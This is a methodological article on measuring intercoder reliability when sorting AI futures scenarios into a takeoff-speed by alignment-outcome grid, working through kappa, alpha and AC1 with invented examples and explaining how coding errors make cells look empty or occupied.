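# Intercoder reliability when classifying AI futures narratives

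## What coding a set of AI scenarios involves

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which people who separately classify the same texts, using the same written rules, reach the same classifications. AI futures narratives are scenarios, forecasts, essays and fiction about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) develops and what follows. Researchers who compare these narratives classify them by variables such as how fast AI improves and whether it ends up doing what people wanted, then ask which combinations no author has covered. If two careful readers would classify the same narrative differently, a combination may look unexplored only because of who did the classifying.

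### A grid of scenarios

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. Language models drafted that report, which the research organisation RAND published, and human researchers revised it. Alignment outcome is whether the AI systems in a narrative end up pursuing what people intended, and which people. An AI that faithfully serves the owners of one company is aligned with them, but most readers would hesitate to call that a good outcome. Authors use both terms in different senses, but simple rules are enough for a first illustration.

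A coder might classify seven invented scenarios by takeoff speed and alignment. Takeoff is fast if it lasts less than a year, moderate if it lasts one to five years, and slow if it lasts longer. Alignment is broad if the AI systems serve people in general, narrow if they serve a small group at everyone else's expense, and failed if they pursue something nobody intended.

| | Broad alignment | Narrow alignment | Failed alignment |
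|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | *The Long Apprenticeship*; *Committee Work* | *Company Town* | (empty) |
| **Moderate takeoff** | *Second Draft* | (empty) | *Drift* |
| **Fast takeoff** | (empty) | *The Keyholders* | *Eleven Weeks* |

A grid of this kind is a scenario space, and each combination of categories is a cell. The seven scenarios occupy six of the nine cells. The cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment is empty because no scenario in the collection carries both codes. This describes only the seven texts and the labels they were given, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim that nobody has thought about AI going wrong gradually.

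Empty cells can help planners find scenarios they have not prepared for. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, concentrating on those that are plausible and consequential but lack adequate preparation. They compare these to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which deserve full planning even if officials think them unlikely. A ministry that had read only the scenarios in occupied cells might have plans for *Eleven Weeks* but none for its slower counterpart. A slow failure would give legislatures years to act, provided they noticed it, whereas in a fast one they would have to rely on the arrangements they already had. However, an empty cell does not show that preparation is missing, because an agency may have plans for a future no one has published a story about and none for one that appears in many books.

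### From texts to codes

Filling in the grid is a form of content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories to count and compare them. GAO's *Content Analysis*, a 1996 guide that the US Congress's audit agency wrote for its own evaluators, illustrates the method with a study of alleged censorship at *Stars and Stripes*, the American military newspaper. Evaluators took the paper's news stories about the military from March 1987 and labelled the image each conveyed as negative, neutral, positive or mixed. They did the same for wire-service stories on similar subjects. They rated 47 per cent of the wire stories negative, against 35 per cent in the paper's European edition and 27 per cent in its Pacific edition. These percentages depend on the evaluators' judgement of what counts as negative.

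Coders need to know the unit of coding, which is how much text a single label covers. GAO lists units ranging from a single word to a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, and warns that whole-text coding is "almost always unreliable". The warning is a rule of thumb, and GAO itself coded whole news stories in the *Stars and Stripes* study. But GAO notes that even a paragraph can contain too many ideas for one label, and an AI scenario can be as long as a book.

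The choice of unit can also determine which cells are empty. Suppose *Eleven Weeks* ends in catastrophe, but its author has added an alternative ending in which engineers catch the fault in time. Coding the whole document by its main ending produces one entry, under fast takeoff and failed alignment. Coding each branch adds a second entry, which fills the blank cell for fast takeoff and broad alignment. Coding each passage gives more detailed evidence, but the researcher then needs another rule to classify the story from its passages, because the grid's entries are stories.

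Such rules belong in the codebook, the document that defines each variable, its categories and the treatment of doubtful cases. The categories must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, or some texts will be misclassified or left out. The rules behind the grid above don't cover every case, because a story in which AI stalls at human level has no takeoff to time and the grid has no row for it. Adding a row would fix this but would also add three cells that might be empty. GAO advises against using more than seven categories per variable in the final analysis, and points out that researchers can merge categories after coding but cannot split them. Expanding three takeoff speeds to five, for example, would mean coding the texts again.

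The wording of a rating scale also affects how consistently coders apply it. In one study of international aid, coders rated how far each project had met its objectives, and their ratings were inconsistent when the scale used short verbal labels such as "fully achieved". Replacing the labels with percentages left some inconsistency, and the coders reached the consistency the study needed only when the scale gave both. GAO suspects that the training sessions between versions also helped.

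Two or more people use the codebook to code the same texts without consulting each other. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff says coders should work only from identical written instructions and be replaceable by others of similar ability. Close acquaintances, or people with a stake in the result, tend to agree for reasons that are not in the codebook. GAO, however, holds that coding is generally quicker and more accurate when coders know the subject. This is hard to reconcile with Krippendorff's advice when the texts are AI scenarios. Coders who already know the vocabulary of takeoff and alignment may have learned it from the same few writers, in which case their agreement partly reflects shared reading. Newcomers lack this common background but may miss technical cues. Training can narrow the gap between the two groups, and Krippendorff allows it if researchers document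 it well enough for another team to repeat.

Researchers then compare the coders' judgements. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes five observers who read newspaper articles about an election, 40 in all, and rated whether each made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. The ratings go into a table with a row for each article and a column for each observer. Some cells are empty because the observers made only 159 of the 200 possible judgements. Researchers usually summarise such a table with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which allow for the agreement expected by chance.

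Most disagreements in the election example were only one step apart on the scale, which is a minor error when rating press coverage. In a scenario grid, a one-step difference moves a story into a neighbouring cell, and if it was the only story in its original cell, that cell is left empty.

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreements between coders. Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, report an experiment in which the lead author and four paid students coded 21 papers on conservation planning for 23 variables and then met to discuss their differences. Average agreement between the lead author and the others rose from 45 per cent before the discussion to 88 per cent after it. Most of the disagreements came from mistakes, such as forgetting to tick a box, entering the wrong number or overlooking a passage. Some of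 the rest came from vague categories (coders variously classed mangroves as a species, as trees and as an ecosystem), and some from papers that left the point unclear.

Krippendorff objects to counting agreement reached through discussion, because settling doubts by consensus produces deceptively high figures. Another team with the same codebook would not have had the same conversation. Beher and colleagues accept that discussion breaks the independence that the usual coefficients assume, so they report plain percentages. The two positions are compatible if the figures are used for different purposes. The 45 per cent is the better guide to what a new team would achieve with the same rules. The 88 per cent describes the cleaned-up dataset, and is a good sign about its quality to the extent that people changed their codes because they had found an error and not because they were outnumbered.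 The experimenters tried to prevent people from giving in to the majority by reminding the group that it did not have to agree.

### Agreement and truth

How much coders disagree depends heavily on how much they have to infer. Manifest content is stated on the page, while latent content has to be worked out from it. Beher and colleagues use a finer division, in which a coder detects something, combines it with other cues, or deduces it. In *Drift*, a dated announcement that a machine has matched the best human scientists is manifest. Takeoff speed has to be inferred, because the coder must decide which event marks human-level AI and which marks AI far beyond it, then count the years between them. Judging the alignment outcome may take a further step, for instance if the narrator is a contented official whom the author expects readers to distrust.

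For manifest content there is an answer key that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. For everything else, somebody has to construct one by judgement, and this limits the kind of reliability that researchers can test. Krippendorff distinguishes three:

- Stability means that the same coder, returning to the same texts later, assigns the same codes.
- Reproducibility, or replicability, means that different coders working independently from the same instructions assign the same codes.
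- Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard.

Accuracy would be the most valuable to know, but trusted standards are rare, and a collection that already has a complete one doesn't need to be coded. Stability is weak evidence because one person can misread a story the same way twice. Intercoder reliability is the remaining kind, reproducibility, which Hayes and Krippendorff regard as the strongest that researchers can feasibly test.

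Coders can agree perfectly on codes that are not valid, meaning that the codes do not capture what the researcher wanted the variable to measure. In *Taming our wild data*, Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) compare this to a darts player who needs the bullseye but consistently hits the double 20. They also warn that pursuing agreement can reduce validity. Some computational linguists have identified sarcasm by searching for set phrases such as "yeah right", a rule that anyone can apply consistently but that is likely to miss a great deal of sarcasm. A codebook for AI scenarios could have the same problem. If it counted takeoff as fast wherever the words "intelligence explosion" appeared, coders would hardly ever disagree, but they would also code takeoff as fast in an essay arguing that no such explosion will happen.

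Shared errors are also harder to catch than disagreements. GAO observes that a group of coders may all be biased in the same direction, and that measuring the bias would require knowing the true codes, which no one does. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to doubt that a cell is empty, but high agreement cannot establish that it is.

### Why a cell may be empty

The blank for slow takeoff and failed alignment may exist because nobody has written such a story, which is the explanation planners usually have in mind when they ask about gaps. Gradual failure may be hard to dramatise, authors may find the combination implausible, or it may not have occurred to them.

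But the story may exist and be missing from the collection because it was published in a language or magazine that the researcher did not search. Such gaps are common in document research. Evaluators who wanted reports on a decade of international development projects could not find one for every project. GAO tells its staff to record the probable reasons for such losses and to abandon the analysis if the losses are substantial.

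A cell may also be blank because the coders put a story that could fill it in another cell. Suppose that in *Drift* AI matches human scientists "early in the 2030s" and becomes too advanced for anyone to understand in the winter of 2036. A coder who counts from 2032 gets less than five years and classifies the takeoff as moderate. One who counts from 2030 gets more than six years and classifies it as slow. The second classification fills the blank cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment, but leaves the cell for moderate takeoff and failed alignment empty.

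Coders can also remove a story from the grid altogether. GAO sensibly recommends leaving out documents that are too ambiguous to code, but this can skew the grid. If authors who write about gradual failure tend to be vague about dates, excluding stories that can't be dated will remove a larger share of stories from the gradual-failure cell than from the others.

A category can be empty because nobody has written a scenario that fits it, because the researcher's search missed one, or because a coder put one in the wrong category. Writing a new scenario fixes the first problem, a wider search fixes the second, and rereading the collected texts fixes the third. Intercoder reliability bears only on the third, since coders can agree perfectly about seven scenarios even if the search missed an eighth.

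## How agreement between coders is measured

Suppose two coders, A and B, read the same 40 invented scenarios and classify takeoff in each as fast, moderate or slow. The table shows A's codes in rows and B's in columns.

| | B: fast | B: moderate | B: slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: fast** | 14 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| **A: moderate** | 4 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| **A: slow** | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 18 | 13 | 9 | 40 |

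The coders agree on 28 of the 40 scenarios (70 per cent), shown along the table's diagonal. They disagree by one step on each of the other 12, so neither coder called a scenario fast that the other called slow. A researcher could report the agreement in this table as 0.54, 0.56, 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the coefficient. The coefficients differ in how much agreement they attribute to chance and how much weight they give to one-step disagreements.

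### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement does not correct for agreement by chance. Two coders who picked among three takeoff speeds at random would still agree on a third of the scenarios, and with only two speeds they would agree on half. Chance agreement is higher still when one category is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a collection with 95 per cent of its items in one category. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 90.5 per cent of the time, so observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

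Several coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when coders agree less often than chance would predict.

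The simplest way to estimate chance agreement is to assume every category is equally likely, as the coefficient S does. With three takeoff speeds, chance agreement is one third, and S is (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55. Artstein and Poesio point out that a researcher can inflate S by adding categories that nobody uses. If the codebook also offered "very slow" and "no takeoff", and neither coder ever chose them, chance agreement would drop to one fifth and S would rise to 0.625 on the same codes.

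### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. It estimates chance agreement from how often each coder actually used each category. A called 17 of the 40 scenarios fast and B called 18 fast. If their codes had nothing to do with the texts, both would call a given scenario fast with probability 17/40 × 18/40, or 0.191. The same sum gives 0.106 for moderate and 0.056 for slow, so chance agreement is 0.353. Then

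kappa = (0.70 − 0.353) / (1 − 0.353) = 0.54

The coders achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they used each category as often as these coders did but assigned them without reading the texts.

### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, although fast against slow is a bigger disagreement than fast against moderate. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, provided for partial credit. The formula is easier to follow in terms of disagreement:

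weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two codes, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. A one-step disagreement has a penalty of 1 in both cases, while a two-step disagreement has a penalty of 2 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic weights.

All 12 disagreements in the example are one step wide, so the observed disagreement is 12/40, or 0.30, whatever the weights. But coders with these habits, coding at random, would have been one step apart on 44 per cent of the scenarios and two steps apart on 21 per cent. The more a two-step disagreement costs, the worse chance looks by comparison:

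| Weights | Cost of two steps | Observed disagreement | Chance disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.647 | 0.54 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.30 | 0.855 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 0.30 | 1.271 | 0.76 |

The rise from 0.54 to 0.76 comes entirely from crediting the coders for avoiding large errors. That credit is appropriate if the researcher plans to compare average takeoff speeds, where a near miss does little harm. In a scenario grid, a near miss still puts the story in the wrong cell, so 0.54 is the more relevant figure. According to Artstein and Poesio, Cohen set no general limits on the weights, which is a good reason for researchers to fix them before they see the codes.

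### Krippendorff's alpha and missing codes

Alpha, like weighted kappa, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, but it defines chance differently. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools the codes from all coders, regardless of who assigned them. Chance disagreement is then the probability that two codes drawn from the pool differ.

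The pool in the takeoff example holds 80 codes: 35 fast, 26 moderate and 19 slow. The probability that two of them match is

(35 × 34 + 26 × 25 + 19 × 18) / (80 × 79) = 0.345

Chance disagreement is therefore 0.655, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.655 = 0.54. This is the nominal version, in which all disagreements count equally. Krippendorff also gives an ordinal version, in which the distance between two categories depends on how many codes lie between them. Ordinal alpha for the takeoff example is 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff report a similar gap for the newspaper ratings of an election challenger, with an ordinal alpha of 0.76 and a nominal alpha of 0.48.

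Pooling makes little difference when two coders use each category at similar rates, as A and B do, but it matters when they favour different categories. If A had chosen moderate and B fast in all 12 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 70. Kappa would rise from 0.536 to 0.545, because coders with such different habits would agree less often by chance, while nominal alpha would fall from 0.542 to 0.517. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect in kappa, since a consistent difference between coders is itself evidence that the instructions are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio are less critical. They compare the coders to two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who seldom agree but whose shared advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. They still recommend pooled chance for testing whether a codebook would work for other coders, which is usually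 the purpose of testing a published scenario grid.

Alpha also works with any number of coders and with missing codes. In Krippendorff's example, four coders sort 12 items into five categories and leave 7 of the 48 possible codes blank. One item received only one code, which is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with. That leaves 40 codes. Each is paired with every other code for the same item, and each pair has a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of codes that the item received.

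One item, for example, received category 2 from three coders and category 3 from the fourth. Krippendorff's method counts each pair in both directions, which gives six matching pairs and six mismatching ones. Each pair has a weight of one third, so the item adds 2 to the matches and 2 to the mismatches, for a total of 4, one for each code. An item with three codes adds a total of 3. Over the whole table, matches total 32 out of 40, so observed disagreement is 0.20. Chance disagreement is 0.779, and nominal alpha is 0.743. A researcher who discarded every item with a blank would have got an alpha of 0.65, because the coders agreed perfectly on three of the four discarded items.

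But the formula does not account for why a code is missing. Suppose B had left blank the two scenarios that A called moderate and B called slow, because B found them too vague to classify. Neither would have a pair of codes to compare, and nominal alpha for the remaining 38 scenarios would be 0.59 instead of 0.54, only because B had skipped two hard cases. Researchers therefore need to report how many codes are missing and whether they are concentrated in particular kinds of story.

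### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet defines chance agreement differently. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that a coder either knows the right category or guesses, and that agreement is due to chance only if at least one coder guessed. Nobody can observe which codes were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the codes are spread across the categories. A more even spread suggests more guessing.

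With two categories, let p be the average share of items that the coders put in one of them. Gwet estimates the probability that a guess was involved as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the codes split evenly and 0 when they all fall in one category. A guess produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). With q categories the formula becomes

chance agreement = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_q(1 − p_q)] / (q − 1)

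AC1 uses the same correction as kappa. In the takeoff example, chance agreement is 0.323 and AC1 is 0.56, which is close to kappa because all three speeds are fairly common. AC1 shares a weakness with S. Its formula includes q, the number of categories, so adding two speeds that nobody uses would raise AC1 from 0.56 to 0.64.

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated data in which 95 per cent of the cases belonged to one category. When both simulated raters guessed 5 per cent of the time, kappa was between 32 and 39 per cent too low on average, while AC1 was within 1 per cent of the true figure. However, the simulated raters were always right when they weren't guessing, as the theory assumes. People who code scenarios can also disagree when they are confident rather than guessing. For example, one coder may have good reasons to date human-level AI in *Drift* to 2030, and another may have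 good reasons to date it to 2032.

### When a category is rare

The choice of coefficient matters far more when very few scenarios fall in a category. Suppose two coders read 100 scenarios and decide whether each belongs in one category, such as slow takeoff with failed alignment.

| | B: in the cell | B: elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: in the cell** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **A: elsewhere** | 3 | 93 | 96 |
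| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 94 scenarios out of 100, yet kappa is only 0.22. Each coder put 96 per cent of the scenarios outside the cell, so the probability that both would do so by chance for a given scenario is 0.96 × 0.96. Adding the small probability that both would put it in the cell gives an expected agreement of 0.923. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 0.077, and the coders achieved about a fifth of that. The next table compares the two examples.

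| | Chance agreement, takeoff | Coefficient, takeoff | Chance agreement, rare cell | Coefficient, rare cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.333 | 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.353 | 0.54 | 0.923 | 0.22 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.345 | 0.54 | 0.923 | 0.22 |
| AC1 | 0.323 | 0.56 | 0.077 | 0.94 |

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Artstein and Poesio argue that the low figure is correct, because coders who can reliably tell two categories apart should be able to agree on the rare one. They show this with some algebra. Let d be the share of items that both coders put in the rare category, and e the share that each coder puts there alone. If both coders use the category equally often,

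kappa = d/(d + e) − e/(1 − d − e)

In the example d is 0.01 and e is 0.03, so kappa is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. The first term is the agreement on the rare cell. Each coder placed four scenarios there, and the other coder placed one of those four there too. The second term is tiny whenever the category is rare, so kappa stays close to 25 per cent, the agreement that matters for the cell.

Under AC1, the lopsided split implies that the coders rarely guessed, so estimated chance agreement is only 0.077. The kappa and AC1 estimates of chance agreement add up to 1 here. As a category becomes rarer, the estimate approaches 1 for kappa and 0 for AC1.

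Suppose both coders had put the one scenario they shared elsewhere, so that their lists for the cell had nothing in common. They would still agree on 94 scenarios out of 100, and AC1 would still be 0.94, but kappa would fall from 0.22 to −0.03. Reporting only AC1 would therefore not show whether the two lists overlapped at all.

The problem has turned up in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators gave the same answer for 84 per cent of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. The researchers concluded that AC1 might always be appropriate to use.

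The evaluators agreed poorly, however, on which trials were community trials. The first evaluator found four, the second none and the third six. Those ten labels are spread over the nine trials on which the evaluators split, so only one trial got the label from more than one evaluator. AC1 measures agreement across the whole collection, most of which was easy to classify, so it is a poor guide to whether the collection contained any community trials or which ones they were. The kappa of 0.04 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1 to 1.

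Every nearly empty cell in a scenario grid produces a table of this shape, because almost all the scenarios belong elsewhere and the coders can easily agree on most of them. Methodologists dispute which coefficient is best in general, but the raw counts are more useful than any coefficient for assessing a claim that a cell is empty. If the counts show that both coders placed one scenario in the cell, only A placed three others there and only B another three, the reader knows there are seven stories to reread.

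### Customary thresholds

Researchers often judge alpha by two cut-offs. An alpha of at least 0.80 counts as reliable, one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower counts as too unreliable to use. Artstein and Poesio trace these cut-offs to a 1980 book by Krippendorff and call his description of the lower one "highly tentative and cautious". Computational linguists nevertheless adopted both as targets after an influential 1996 paper by Carletta. By 2004, Krippendorff considered even 0.80 a low standard. In a 2002 textbook, Neuendorf concluded that everyone would accept 0.90 and that 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

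Medical researchers are more likely to use the bands that Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

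The takeoff codes show how much the interpretation of a coefficient depends on the scale. An unweighted kappa of 0.54 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, while a nominal alpha of 0.54 is too low to use by Krippendorff's standard. Quadratic weights raise kappa for the same codes to "substantial". For the rare cell, kappa is "fair", while an AC1 of 0.94 would be "almost perfect". The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the bands for AC1 because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values.

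Neither scale accounts for the consequences of a coding error. An alpha of 0.75 may be good enough for a rough estimate of how many published scenarios have a fast takeoff, but it is much less reassuring if one misclassified story would overturn the conclusion. Better-than-chance agreement doesn't mean the coding is reliable enough, either. Cohen called that finding trivial in 1960, since researchers normally expect much more of their measurements.

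### Small collections

A coefficient computed from a few dozen texts is a rough estimate. For the 40 takeoff scenarios, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa of about 0.32 to 0.75, or from "fair" to "substantial" agreement.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping alpha, which means drawing random samples from the observed pairs of codes, recomputing alpha for each sample and looking at the spread. They drew 10,000 samples for the 40 newspaper articles. The ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was a 95 per cent probability that the true figure was below 0.80 and about a 1 per cent probability that it was below 0.70. These probabilities are more informative than a report that 0.76 lies between two cut-offs.

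Rare categories need much larger samples. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that each category should be common enough in the test sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. Slow takeoff makes up 24 per cent of the codes in the first example, so the rule requires about 89 scenarios, more than twice as many as the coders read. For a cell that holds 4 per cent of scenarios, chance would produce an agreement only 16 times in 10,000, so the rule requires more than 3,000 scenarios, which a researcher with a few hundred AI stories cannot supply.

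A recent study of AI governance shows how unstable agreement figures become with very few items. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make, and rates each one's readiness on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". An engineer rated seven of the 20 without seeing Ansari's ratings, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. As in the takeoff example, the raters had no large disagreements, so kappa was higher with the heavier weights.

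Ansari chose quadratic weights before comparing the ratings, reported all three figures and warned against reading much into the 0.74. One more agreement would have raised it to 0.87, and one more one-step disagreement of the same kind would have lowered it to about 0.62. The ratings were also lopsided, since Ansari had rated five of the seven mechanisms as currently deployable.

The abstract gives only the 0.74, alongside the finding that 15 of the 20 mechanisms already have commercial technology behind them. Both disagreements are relevant to that finding, because in each case Ansari chose "currently deployable" and the engineer chose the next category, "near-term". Of the five mechanisms in the sample that Ansari considered deployable, the engineer agreed on three.

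## How coding errors create and hide empty regions

Kappa and alpha measure how often coders agree, but a claim that a cell is empty depends on whether coders put each story in the right cell. To judge that from an agreement score, a researcher needs a model of how coders make mistakes. Even a simple model shows that coding that passes the customary thresholds can leave a surprising number of cells wrong.

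### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a variable has three equally common categories, such as three takeoff speeds. A coder picks the correct category with probability a, and otherwise is equally likely to pick either of the wrong ones. Two coders make their mistakes independently. They agree if both are right, which has probability a², or if both make the same mistake. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and half of the time they choose the same wrong category, so

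agreement = a² + (1 − a)²/2

Chance agreement is one third, and putting that into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = ((3a − 1)/2)²

A kappa of 0.80 implies that each coder is right about 93 per cent of the time. The kappa of 0.54 for the 40 takeoff scenarios would imply about 82 per cent.

A coder places a story in its true cell only by coding every variable correctly. With five variables, the same accuracy a on each, and independent errors, the probability of this is a⁵.

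| Kappa on each variable | Accuracy on each variable | Story lands in its true cell | Cell with one story looks empty | Cell with three stories looks empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 69% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.667 | 0.88 | 52% | 48% | 11% |
| 0.49 | 0.80 | 33% | 67% | 30% |

The last two columns leave out stories that a coder wrongly moves into the cell, which could make an emptied cell look occupied. A cell with three stories looks empty only if the coder misplaces all three, so this is much less likely than for a cell with one. But someone looking for neglected futures is mostly interested in combinations that very few authors have tried.

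Coding errors are much less likely to make an occupied cell look empty when the grid has fewer variables. In a grid with only takeoff and alignment, a cell with one story would look empty 14 per cent of the time at a kappa of 0.80, 23 per cent at 0.667 and 36 per cent at 0.49.

### Empty cells that look occupied

Coders also put stories into cells where they don't belong. Take the two-variable grid again, with accuracy of 0.93 on each variable. Suppose 20 stories have fast takeoff and failed alignment, and no story has moderate takeoff and failed alignment. To put one of the 20 in the empty cell, a coder must code alignment correctly and takeoff as moderate, one of the two wrong speeds. The probability is 0.93 × 0.035, or about 0.033, for each story. The chance that at least one of the 20 ends up in the empty cell is 1 − (1 − 0.033)²⁰, or 49 per cent.

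Splitting the errors evenly understates the chance that the empty cell looks occupied, because coders in the earlier takeoff example never disagreed by more than one step. If a coder who misjudges a fast takeoff always calls it moderate, that chance rises to 74 per cent.

A second coder can reduce either kind of error, but the usual ways of combining two sets of codes reduce one and increase the other. The next table shows the results of three combination rules on the two-variable grid at a kappa of 0.80.

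| A cell counts as occupied if | Cell with one story looks empty | Empty cell next to 20 stories looks occupied |
|---|---|---|
| One coder, working alone, puts a story there | 14% | 49% |
| Either of two coders puts a story there | 2% | 74% |
| Both coders put the same story there | 25% | 2% |

Researchers who want to claim that a cell is empty should count any story that either coder placed there, because their main risk is missing a story that belongs in it. They should require both coders to agree on a story's placement before claiming that authors have already covered a combination.

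Most blanks in a large grid exist because there are fewer stories than cells, not because of coding errors. Five variables with three categories each produce 243 cells, so 60 stories leave at least 183 empty. Suppose each story has its own cell and the occupied cells are a random selection. At a kappa of 0.80, one coder's errors would make about 17 occupied cells look empty and about 13 empty cells look occupied. The number of blanks would rise only from 183 to about 187, even though about 30 cells were wrong. The coded grid can therefore still show accurately that about three quarters of the cells are empty, but it may be wrong about any particular cell.

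### Less convenient assumptions

Coders' mistakes on different variables are unlikely to be independent. A vague story may mislead them about takeoff, alignment and the other variables, which concentrates the errors on fewer stories. At an accuracy of 0.93, the share of stories in their true cells could range from 65 per cent, if no story had more than one mistake, to 93 per cent, if all the mistakes fell on the same stories. The 69 per cent in the first table is close to the bottom of that range. Clustering improves accuracy for the average cell, but if stories of gradual failure tend to be the vague ones, the mistakes will cluster in the cell the researcher is asking about.

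Categories of unequal size can hide the same problem. In a set of 100 stories, 60 might have a fast takeoff, 30 a moderate one and 10 a slow one. If coders get 97 per cent of the fast and moderate stories right but only 60 per cent of the slow ones, and every error puts a story in an adjacent category, expected kappa is still 0.81 because there are too few slow stories to lower it much. Yet these coders would put a slow-takeoff story in the wrong cell of the two-variable grid 44 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent under the simple model.

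Mistakes that the coders share are worse, because they raise agreement and lower accuracy. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, prove that when a variable has more than two categories, even perfect agreement is compatible with both coders being wrong about every text. Agreement does set an upper limit. The average accuracy of two coders cannot exceed

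(1 + agreement)/2

because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. A kappa of 0.80 in the simple model means agreement of 0.867, so average accuracy can be at most 0.933. The model's own figure is 0.930. Accuracy can therefore hardly be better than the first table supposes, but it can be far worse.

Suppose that on each variable, one text in ten leads both coders to treat the same wrong category as the right one. If these misreadings are spread evenly over the categories, kappa stays at 0.80, and nothing else in the two coders' tables would reveal them. But accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.84, and the chance that a five-variable cell with one story looks empty rises from 31 to 58 per cent.

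A coding rule can also bias all coders in the same direction. In *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, Benoit (2011) gives the extreme example of a rule that assigns every passage of a party manifesto to the category "Economic growth: positive". Coders who followed it would agree completely and leave every other category empty. A milder rule would date human-level AI from the last relevant milestone in a story instead of the first. This would shorten every measured takeoff, and coders who followed the rule could all leave the slow-takeoff row empty.

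Coders may already have such a bias. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017), ten coders classified 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. Party names were attached to the statements at random, and some statements had no name. Coders were more likely to classify a statement as favourable to immigration if it was attributed to the Greens, and less likely to classify it as hostile if it was attributed to a populist radical-right party. The second effect is the opposite of what that party's reputation would suggest. Mainstream parties' names made no difference. The results suggest that coders rely on the name mainly when a statement is ambiguous.

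The reputations of writers about AI may also influence coders. A coder who knows that an author expects catastrophe may see failed alignment in an ending that would otherwise seem open, and a second coder who knows this may well do the same. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI scenarios, and the radical-right result suggests that the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

### Conclusions that rest on empty cells

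Coding errors do more damage when a researcher uses the pattern of empty and occupied cells to explain something. Political scientists do this in qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. They list every possible combination in a "truth table", which is much like a scenario grid with an outcome attached. They then record which cases fall under each combination and whether the outcome occurred, and use logic to reduce the table to a short statement.

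Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tests how well the method withstands coding errors. The data cover 16 countries and four yes-or-no conditions: a strong left-wing party, strong unions, a corporatist industrial system (in which employers and unions bargain centrally, often with the government) and a socially homogeneous population. The outcome is a strong welfare state. The countries occupy only seven of the 16 possible combinations of conditions. The analysis finds two routes to a strong welfare state. Both require strong unions and corporatism, along with either a strong left-wing party or a homogeneous population.

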